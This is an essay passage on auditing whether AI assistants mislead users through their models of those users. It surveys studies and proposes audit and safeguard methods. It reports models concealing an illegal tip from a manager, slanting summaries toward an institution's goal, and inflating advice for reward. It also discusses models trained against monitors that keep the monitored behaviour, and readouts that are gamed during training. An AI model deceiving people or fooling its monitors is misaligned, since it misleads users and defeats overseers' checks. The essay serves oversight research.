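More recently, *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) varied what the listener knew. Two open models played a trading system that had acted on an illegal tip, and a manager asked whether the system had received inside information. Gemma 4 26B's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when the manager didn't already know about it, and Qwen 3.6 27B's was 13 points higher. These are averages, and the differences depended heavily on how the question was worded. They were 59 and 25 points with positively framed questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones.

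How a model represents its listener can affect whether it favors a misleading answer, but an auditor who tries only one wording could get almost any result. A single answer is also weak evidence, because Shkolnikov found that random word choice sometimes produced a false answer even when the model favored the true one.

Some researchers would leave intention out of the definition of deception. *AI Deception* (2025) defines it by whether a signal systematically induces false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the sender's favor. This definition is easier to test, and it may be enough for a regulator who wants to stop the harm. But it would treat an assistant that regularly mistakes novices for experts the same as one that exploits them, although the first needs a better user model and the second needs different aims.

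### Scoring how far an answer misleads

Sentences about pass rates are unusually easy to score. For whole conversations, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, propose a measure called belief misalignment:

misalignment = (distance from the truth afterward − distance from the truth beforehand) / number of statements by the speaker.

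The distance is the sum of the gaps between the listener's degree of belief in each relevant claim and that claim's true value, which is 1 or 0. The true value of "the product is safe" is 0, so the bare sentence scores 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 for the novice and about 0.01 for the expert.

Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 dialogues were. Their ratings correlated more strongly with belief misalignment (0.79) than with a count of false statements (0.61), though a measure of how much the listener's beliefs changed in either direction came close (0.74). A language model stood in for the listener and estimated her beliefs, so the misalignment score is only as accurate as those estimates. A user model could make the stand-in resemble the actual person.

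Whether advice counts as honest can depend on who is assumed to be listening. In *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), a model sees a number between 0 and 1 and advises someone who wants to know it, but earns more if that person's estimate is too high by a fixed amount. Most of the models added that amount to the true number. If the number was 0.50 and the amount 0.12, they would say 0.62. A listener who knows this can subtract 0.12 and get the true number, while one who takes the advice literally will be wrong by 0.12.

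An auditor can also look for slant without modeling a listener. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, gave models three favorable and three unfavorable facts about a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as increasing adoption. Across 160 scenarios, the models rarely dropped facts for the sake of the goal, but they tended to put the favorable ones earlier and describe them more kindly, for example by calling a maximum of $8,900 "just $8,900". The comparison shows that the goal influenced the summaries, but it doesn't show whether any reader formed a false belief.

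The answer check assumes that listeners respond mainly to the evidence in an answer. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) provides some support for this. In two experiments with 2,193 US adults, conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The effect persisted when the researchers announced the AI's persuasive aim, halved the length of its replies or replaced the conversation with a single message. It weakened substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts and arguments. If this holds more widely, the transcript contains much of what an auditor needs.

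### Can assistants tell what a user wrongly believes?

How often the audit will find honest mistakes depends on how well assistants infer people's false beliefs. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 390 scenarios in which a user's request rests on a false belief. In the paper's example, a user sees an error about a missing software package and asks an assistant to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different environment, so reinstalling it won't help.

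The researchers first asked six models, in separate calls, to identify the user's belief and to solve the problem. They then asked for both in one call and told the models to use the inferred belief in the solution. Another model scored the answers out of 100 against checklists. The table gives the four strongest models' average scores over four subject areas.

| Model | Belief, asked separately | Solution, asked separately | Solution, told to use the belief | Same, after 10 turns |
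|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 | 24 | 37 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46 | 33 | 38 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56 | 42 | 48 | 62 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 45 | 20 | 31 | 62 |

Given a single request, the models identified only about half of what the checklists required about the user's belief. Telling them to use the belief raised their solution scores by 5 to 13 points. A general instruction to reason step by step helped GPT-5.6 Sol much less, with a score of 26 compared with 37 when it was told to use the belief. All four models did far better when given ten turns of conversation.

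Every scenario contains a mistake, so a model that infers misconceptions everywhere is not penalized. Qwen3.8-27B was also both the judge and one of the models evaluated, though its judgments matched those of human experts 83% to 87% of the time.

These results complicate the audit, because an assistant may identify the novice's misconception when asked, then answer as if she didn't have it. The auditor would see a correct user model and a misleading answer, and might call this deliberate when the assistant had only failed to use what it had inferred. Rerunning the conversation with a changed outcome, as Ward and colleagues propose, would help the auditor tell whether the assistant misled her intentionally. Displaying the belief that the answer presupposes would also help, if the readout is reliable.

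Ruan and colleagues also gave models the user's true belief and background, which generally improved the models' solutions. When they supplied another user's belief and background instead, average scores fell for every model tested. Correcting a wrong user model should therefore improve the answers as well as the audit.

The same problem appears in real work. Experts examined 100 conversations between programmers and coding agents, each with more than eight turns, and judged the user's instructions incomplete or incorrect in 47. They traced 42 of these to what the user could see, preferred or assumed. The agents recognized the flaw in the instructions and acted on it in only 9 of the 47 cases (19%). In 22 they followed the instructions literally, and in 16 they asked for clarification, but their questions accepted the user's mistaken view of the problem.

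### Four objections

The display in the example shows "expert", which is an attribute, not a belief. An expert in statistics may know nothing about this particular test, so the auditor had to assume that experts know its true pass rate. Most existing displays have this problem because they show traits. The answer check needs a stated belief, such as "thinks one in ten unsafe products pass". Without one, an auditor can repeat the calculation for a range of plausible beliefs. The bare sentence leaves listeners anywhere from 51% to 90% sure that the product is safe, depending on what they believe about the test, so the auditor can conclude from the range alone that some users need the qualification.

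The listener check only asks the novice whether she holds a belief, so she can answer even though she can't see that the belief is false. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, a model restated each participant's conspiracy belief in a sentence, and only 88 of the 1,017 people who had passed the earlier screening called the summary inaccurate. Participants had just explained the belief in their own words, so judging the summary was easier than confirming an assistant's guess.

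People check the display less reliably when it flatters them. None of Britland's programming students corrected an entry that credited them with knowledge they lacked, and the novice might likewise accept being labelled an "expert". An auditor should therefore ask her how many unsafe products she would expect to pass, and compare her number with the assistant's.

Showing a user what the assistant thinks she believes can also change that belief. If the novice reads that she thinks one in ten unsafe products pass, she may start to doubt it, and she may have looked up the true figure by the time the auditor asks. Her reaction can also change the assistant's user model. The audit therefore has to use the user model recorded before she saw anything, and ideally her own estimate from the same moment. An auditor could collect such estimates by questioning a random sample of users before they receive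 an answer. The company would have to store the user model with each answer, which means keeping more personal information.

The most serious objection is that an assistant may misjudge users in whichever way excuses its conduct. If it earns a commission on a sale, mistaking a novice for an expert lets it leave out a warning that a novice would need, and each case will look like an honest mistake. Only a comparison across many users can reveal this. Suppose the assistant mistakes 10% of novices for experts when it has nothing to sell. Among 200 novices, that would be about 20 mistakes, and chance would rarely raise the total above 29. If the same assistant makes 40 such mistakes among 200 novices when it earns a commission, the commission is probably affecting its model of the user.

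Shkolnikov made a similar comparison for false statements, between denials that protect the model's gains and false confessions that gain it nothing. He couldn't determine whether the gains mattered because the models didn't represent them reliably enough. Nobody seems to have tried the comparison on user models. It would need a commission-free baseline, because an assistant's model of its users could be skewed for innocent reasons, such as training data in which most people who asked about safety tests were engineers. An assistant or company could also deliberately distort the display itself, which is a separate problem.

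### Measuring people's beliefs instead

A skeptic could reply that we don't need a visible user model to check whether an assistant misleads people, because we can ask them what they believe before and after the conversation and compare both answers with the truth.

This approach has produced clearer evidence about people than any user model has. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when told to argue for the theory, and lowered it by 12.1 points when told to argue against it. Participants rated the arguments for the theory as stronger than those against it, so asking users whether they found an answer helpful would not have revealed the harm.

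The researchers also told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still raised belief by 4.6 points when arguing for the theories, about 91% of which were false. Some of that increase may come from the 6% of its claims that were clearly false. But the result suggests that the method can detect when people are misled by mostly true statements, as the novice is.

The method requires an auditor who knows the truth, so it works best for questions like those in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), which measures changes in confidence about science, logic and probability problems with objectively correct answers. People's ratings can also drift without persuasion. To rule this out, Costello, Pennycook and Rand used a comparison group of 203 participants who talked to the AI about unrelated subjects, such as cats and dogs. An ordinary user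 has no comparison group, so they can learn little about a single answer from a change in their own rating.

Measured beliefs also can't show why someone was misled. The novice ends at 90% whether the assistant mistook her for an expert or wanted her to buy. The expert who heard a sentence meant for a novice barely changes her mind, so the method detects no problem.

| | Two-part audit | Beliefs before and after | Wording with and without a goal |
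|---|---|---|---|
| A true sentence misleads the novice | Detects it if the display covers her belief about the test | Detects it | Detects it only if the goal changed the wording |
| The assistant takes a novice for an expert | Detects it | Misses it | Misses it |
| A misleading answer happens to reach an expert | Detects it | Misses it | May detect it |
| Listeners react in a way the auditor didn't predict | Misses it | Detects it | Misses it |
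| Main requirement | An accurate record of the user model | Participants, a comparison group and a known truth | A list of the relevant facts |

Developers may also train on outcomes, which is another reason not to rely on them alone. Abdulhai and colleagues used belief misalignment as a penalty in training a small model to sell houses. Its misalignment score fell to 0.11, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary assistant version of a similar model, but it also did worse at its task (0.40 against 0.53). Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that training with feedback on behavior alone can't guarantee an honest system, even if the feedback is always correct. The system may instead learn to give answers that people would judge to be true. These match honest answers during training but can differ from them on questions people can't check. An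 assistant could similarly do well on every before-and-after test and still mislead users about things the testers don't know.

Measuring users' beliefs is still the best way to check the audit itself. If the auditor predicts from the displays and the answer check that a group of users will end up 55% confident, but they end up 90% confident, the prediction is wrong somewhere. Asking the same users what they knew about the test would show whether the error is in the assistant's picture of them or in the auditor's assumptions about how people respond to evidence.

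## Who could game a visible user model?

An audit of whether an assistant was honest with a user relies on a record of what the assistant thought the user knew. The record loses its value if someone has been *gaming* the displayed user model, which means manipulating it for advantage in a way that makes it less accurate or less informative. Users could enter false corrections, and companies could display a profile that their product doesn't use. An assistant could also learn in training to display a user model that looks right but isn't.

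### Users who enter false corrections

The theory of *strategic classification* deals with people who change the information a classifier receives about them to get a better decision. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) gives the example of loan applicants who open or close credit cards or bank accounts to raise their credit scores.

In the standard model, each person has features *x* and a true label *y*, which is +1 if the favorable decision would be correct and −1 if it wouldn't. People can change their features only within limits. If a reachable set of features *z* gets a favorable decision from the classifier *h* (*h*(*z*) = +1), the person switches to it. The decision-maker loses 1 point if *h*(*z*) differs from *y* and nothing otherwise.

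*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) points out that gaming a classifier harms the decision-maker only when the person's true label is negative (*y* = −1). An applicant who closes an old account to get a loan does the bank no harm if they would have repaid it anyway. Some false corrections to a user model are also harmless. When a TalkTuner participant got better answers after setting the wrong gender, the display became less accurate, but the problem was that the chatbot gave one gender worse answers.

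People adapt their behavior to what they think an algorithm tracks. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player that played songs at random and analyzed how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would rely more on their likes and dislikes, and others that it would rely more on how long they listened. The first group rated an average of 11.7 songs, and the second group 6.4.

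Some of that difference could come from people following a hint. But the researchers had also told a random half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end. This half rated 3.6 more songs than the rest, and clicked more often on controls that the instructions never mentioned. In a survey afterward, nearly half of the participants said they did such things on real platforms. Some ignored content they liked to avoid getting too much of it, and several kept separate accounts for different moods.

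*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicted that strategic behavior by users would be "relatively limited". The music experiment makes that harder to believe. The paper also predicted that users would have less reason to manipulate a system if they could tell it their preferences openly, which seems more plausible. Someone who skips a song she likes sends a false signal because she can't tell the system "I like this, but don't play more of it." A profile page that accepts corrections lets her tell it that directly.

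Cen and colleagues also distinguish between people who want a *favorable* decision, like most loan applicants, and people who want a *correct* one, like most music listeners. A user who corrects an assistant is usually like the music listeners, because she gets worse advice if its model of her is wrong. The exceptions are users who want something that an accurate user model would lead the assistant to withhold.

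### Which corrections can an assistant accept?

The answer depends mostly on who bears the cost of a lie.

| Correction | Who bears the cost if it is false | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| "My budget is $2,000" | The user, who hears about laptops she can't afford | Accept it |
| "I know how safety tests work" | The user, who misses an explanation | Accept it, or ask one question first |
| "I'm an adult" | A minor whom the restrictions protect | Ask for evidence before lifting them |
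| "I have a professional reason to ask" | Possibly other people | Keep the safeguard without better evidence |

An assistant can accept the first two corrections on the user's word because a user who lies about them hurts only herself. Lying about the third may also hurt only the user, but that correction would remove a protection that exists because minors may make bad choices for themselves. An assistant therefore can't accept it, or any other correction that would loosen a safeguard, on the user's word. Such corrections matter because whether a model refuses a request depends partly on how it interprets the user's intent, as Holmov and colleagues found.

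*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) recommends that institutions base decisions on features that causally affect the real outcome, which could make lying less useful. A loan applicant who improves a causal feature becomes a better borrower, whereas improving a merely correlated feature only makes the applicant look like one.

A question is a better way to check a user's knowledge than a checkbox. A novice can tick "expert" without learning anything, but if the assistant asks her how many unsafe products pass a safety test and she looks up the answer, she has learned what she needed to know. Intentions are harder to check, because a malicious user can look up the right answer to any question about them and still be malicious.

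Even a harmless lie can confuse an audit. If the novice has set her profile to "expert" and the assistant then gives her the bare sentence about the safety test, she is misled as badly as before. The auditor will find that the user model is wrong and may conclude that the assistant inferred it badly, unless the record shows that she made the entry herself.

### Companies that show a different profile

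A company may want to show users a short, harmless profile while its product uses a more detailed one, because the short version may reassure customers and the detailed one may be worth more to advertisers. The best evidence on how well displayed profiles match the systems behind them comes from online advertising, where companies began showing people their profiles long before chatbots had memory.

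Google's Ad Settings page listed the interests and demographics Google had inferred from a user's browsing, and let the user edit them. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, tested the page with AdFisher, a program that runs simulated users in web browsers. In one experiment, 500 simulated users visited websites about substance abuse while another 500 waited. All of them then opened a news site and recorded the ads. The first group saw 3,309 ads for Watershed, a rehabilitation center, which made up about 16% of all their ads. The second group saw none. Yet the Ad Settings pages of all 500 users in the first group listed no interests.

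Edits to the same page did affect ads. After visiting a dating site, simulated users who deleted the dating interest saw different ads from those who kept it, so the control was more than what the researchers call a "placebo button", though not every repeat of this kind of test found a difference. A page can therefore pass a test of its controls and still leave out something sensitive that affects what the user sees.

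In another experiment, two groups of simulated job seekers differed only in the gender they had set on the page. The men saw ads for a coaching service for "$200k+" jobs 1,852 times and the women 318 times. There was no significant difference in later runs, but a woman who knew of the first result would have had good reason to enter a false gender.

Datta and colleagues couldn't determine who was responsible for any of this. For example, the rehabilitation center may have chosen to advertise to people who had visited its website. An outside experiment can show that a display is incomplete without showing that anyone meant to deceive.

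Facebook offered a similar page and a "Why am I seeing this?" button beside each ad. In 2018, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues tested both in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* by buying ads aimed at volunteers who had installed their browser extension. Because they had chosen the targeting criteria, they could compare them with Facebook's explanations. Across 79 experiments with two or three criteria each, no explanation named more than one.

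When the criteria were of the same type, such as two interests, the explanation named the more common one. Andreou and colleagues warned that an advertiser could use this to hide a sensitive criterion behind one that applies to almost everyone. According to Quartz, Facebook replied that it aims to catch malicious advertisers when it reviews ads before publication.

Some explanations also contained false suggestions. In 65 experiments the researchers specified no location, but the explanations said that the advertiser might want to reach people near wherever the volunteer was. The researchers don't think Facebook did this on purpose. Facebook did deliberately leave off the profile page everything it got from data brokers, companies that trade in personal data. A Facebook representative explained that Facebook hadn't collected this data itself. But close to half of the criteria available to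 advertisers came from data brokers, so a user who studied her page would still have missed much of what advertisers could use.

### Fairwashing

A company could also build a false explanation that fits its real decisions. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, use that word for promoting the false impression that a machine learning model respects ethical values. Their program, LaundryML, looks for a short list of rules that reproduces most of an unfair model's decisions while appearing fairer. It tries to minimize

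(1 − *β*) × disagreement + *β* × unfairness + *λ* × *K*,

where disagreement is the share of decisions that the rules get differently from the real model, unfairness is the gap in approval rates between two groups, and *K* is the number of rules. The company chooses *β* according to how much it cares about looking fair, and *λ* according to how much it wants a short list.

Suppose a bank's model approves 30 of 50 men and 20 of 50 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. A list of rules that rejects five of the approved men and accepts five of the rejected women approves 25 of each, which removes the gap. It still agrees with the model on 90 of 100 decisions. With *β* = 0.5 and equally long lists, the honest description scores 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 for its gap, and the laundered one scores 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 for its disagreements with the model. The program selects the laundered one because its score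 is lower.

LaundryML needs only the model's decisions, not access to its workings. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations like LaundryML's also fit decisions about people outside the data used to build them, and can carry over to other models. The paper concludes that detecting fairwashing will be difficult in practice.

A company could disguise a user model in the same way. Suppose an assistant gives shorter answers to people it takes to be poorly educated, and the entry on their profile pages is "Prefers short answers". Most users would find the entry inoffensive, and it predicts the assistant's behavior very well. But it fails the control test, because a user who deletes it will still get short answers.

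### When the system changes and the display doesn't

A display can also mislead users when no one plans to deceive them. Meta lets Facebook users choose "See less" for an ad topic. Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, recruited 201 people and asked a random half to choose "See less" for either parenting or weight control. The change in the share of ads about these topics didn't differ significantly between people who used the setting and people who didn't.

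This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Among people assigned to parenting, the share of related ads fell from 16.3% to 13.9% for those who used the control and rose from 13.0% to 19.1% for the others, as we would expect if the control worked. Only 46 people used it for parenting and 28 for weight control, and each participant supplied at most 22 ads. The researchers also sent participants who had no related ads to the websites of relevant advertisers, which gave Meta a new reason to show them such ads. The control may well have had a weak effect that the study was too small to detect.

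Castleman and Korolova suspect that Meta designed its ad control for a time when advertisers picked audiences by interest. Now that an AI system often picks the audience from people's behavior, there may be no interest, such as parenting, for the control to switch off. An assistant's answers similarly depend on the model's activations as well as on the saved notes that users can edit. If companies come to rely less on notes, a profile page could still list the notes accurately but show users less of what shapes the answers.

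Regulation can leave the same kind of gap. EU law forbids platforms to show minors ads based on profiling, but the ban covers only ads that platforms are paid to promote. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) simulated three pairs of TikTok users, each a minor and an adult, for ten days. They found no profiling of minors in the ads that the law covers. Other commercial videos, such as influencers' paid partnerships, matched the minors' interests five to eight times more strongly than formal ads shown to adults matched the adults' interests.

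The study covered only three pairs of accounts, and it doesn't show that TikTok or its advertisers moved to these videos to avoid the law. But a rule that covered only saved notes about users could lead to a similar outcome, because a company could comply by saving fewer notes and letting the model infer more during each conversation.

### Assistants that learn to look right

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A school that depends on its test scores may teach pupils to pass the test and neglect the rest of the subject. The display of a user model is also a measure, and it can become a target if a company trains its assistant on what the display shows.

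If a company puts a "That's right" button beside each entry in the user model and rewards the assistant whenever a user presses it, the assistant can earn the reward either by understanding its users better or by writing entries they like to read. Britland's students left flattering errors uncorrected, so labelling a novice an "expert" could earn more approval than an accurate label would.

A readout taken from the activations can also be gamed. A linear probe responds to only one direction in the activations, and the model can carry information about the user in many others. If training rewards the right reading, it may change the activations just enough to produce that reading without changing the information that shapes the answer. The display would then correctly show "novice" while the novice got an answer written for an expert. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because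 training reinforces whatever earns the reward.

Readings can fail to match behavior, as they did with Transluce's one-layer decoder. Experiments have found that a language model trained to satisfy a monitor can learn to do so while continuing the behavior the monitor is supposed to detect. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens with a display of the user model.

### Safeguards

The simplest defense is to check whether a user's edits change the assistant's answers. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) developed a good method for this kind of check on TikTok in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. They copied an account's viewing history to new accounts, confirmed that the copies got similar recommendations, and then had the copies respond differently to cooking videos. These videos made up 30.5% of what TikTok showed to copies that kept watching them, 16% for copies that skipped them,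 and 4.75% for copies that marked them "Not Interested". The button works, although TikTok puts it in a menu where many users won't find it.

The researchers then had some accounts start watching the unwanted topic again. In 5 of 15 runs, accounts that had used the button soon got significantly more of the topic than accounts that kept using it. For accounts that had only skipped the videos, this happened in 11 of 15 runs. TikTok may not have done anything wrong, since a person who starts watching cooking videos again may have changed her mind. But a recovering gambler who watches one betting video may not want that to outweigh her explicit request.

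An auditor could copy the novice's account in the same way, change "expert" to "novice" in one copy, and ask the same questions from both over several weeks. The corrected copy should keep getting the explanation of the safety test. This would expose a laundered profile or an outdated control, but not an entry missing from the page, as the substance-abuse case shows. To find missing entries, the auditor has to change what the simulated user says instead, and look for lasting changes in the answers that don't correspond to any change on the page.

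A company can guard against Goodhart's law by keeping some readouts out of training and using them only for checking. Suppose the displayed readout and a reserved one each identify 70 of 100 novices. If after training the displayed readout identifies 95 and the reserved one 72, most of the improvement is probably limited to the displayed readout. The reserved readout has to differ enough from the displayed one that training doesn't distort both. It also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because a company that keeps discarding models until one passes the check is selecting for models that pass it, whether or not they are more accurate.

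A company may behave differently during an outside audit. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes a platform that uses a lenient content filter during an audit and brings back the stricter, possibly biased one afterward. It proposes that auditors compare the platform's responses with data they have labelled themselves. For user models, auditors could first ask volunteers what they know about a subject, then compare their answers with the assistant's model of them.

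*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) presents a cryptographic method that makes cheating harder by hiding from the company which of its answers the auditor will use. Suppose the auditor needs 100 answers, and the company would have to falsify 20 of them to look fair. The company can do that easily if it knows which 100 will be used. If they are hidden among 10,000, it has to falsify about 2,000, which an auditor is much more likely to notice. The method doesn't require changing the model.

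Audits also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier studies of the platform. This took about nine person-months. The paper found that the situation had changed significantly in three years, and that choosing a different metric could produce completely different findings. Assistants change at least as fast as TikTok, so a single audit is weak evidence about next year's product.

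Logs of corrections would make repeated checks easier. Facebook's profile page kept no history, although Andreou and colleagues found that an average of 4.3% of a user's entries changed each day. A useful log would record each entry, whether it came from the user or the assistant, and when it changed. The user could then see whether the product had quietly restored something she had corrected, and the company could notice a new profession entered just before a request that depends on it. But a log of deleted entries preserves what the user wanted to remove. Any log is also only as reliable as whoever keeps it, which is a reason to give users their own copy.

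### Would hiding the user model prevent gaming?

Users try to game hidden systems too, so the risk that some will distort a display doesn't make it worthless. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* assumes that people who can't see a classifier will still try to influence it, and many of the music listeners said they did this on platforms that don't explain their algorithms. In *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (2021), users changed how they interacted with a recommender system to steer it.

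Visibility makes users' gaming more precise, as the difference between 11.7 and 6.4 ratings suggests. This is an advantage for most attributes, because an explicit correction is easier to interpret than a skipped song.

The case for showing the user model is clearer when the concern is gaming by companies. A company that hides its model has no need to falsify anything. Outsiders can test a published profile, and the audits of Google and Facebook were possible because auditors could compare a profile page with the ads. Training is a problem only if the company trains on the display, which it can avoid while still showing the display to users.

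The case for hiding the system's judgment of a user is strongest when it suspects bad intent, because a malicious user would see from a live reading whether a lie had worked. Viégas and Wattenberg wanted users to get a warning when a system judges them negatively, and an honest user who has phrased something badly would benefit from one. As a compromise, a company could tell users when suspicion has limited an answer and let them appeal, without showing a score that changes as they type.
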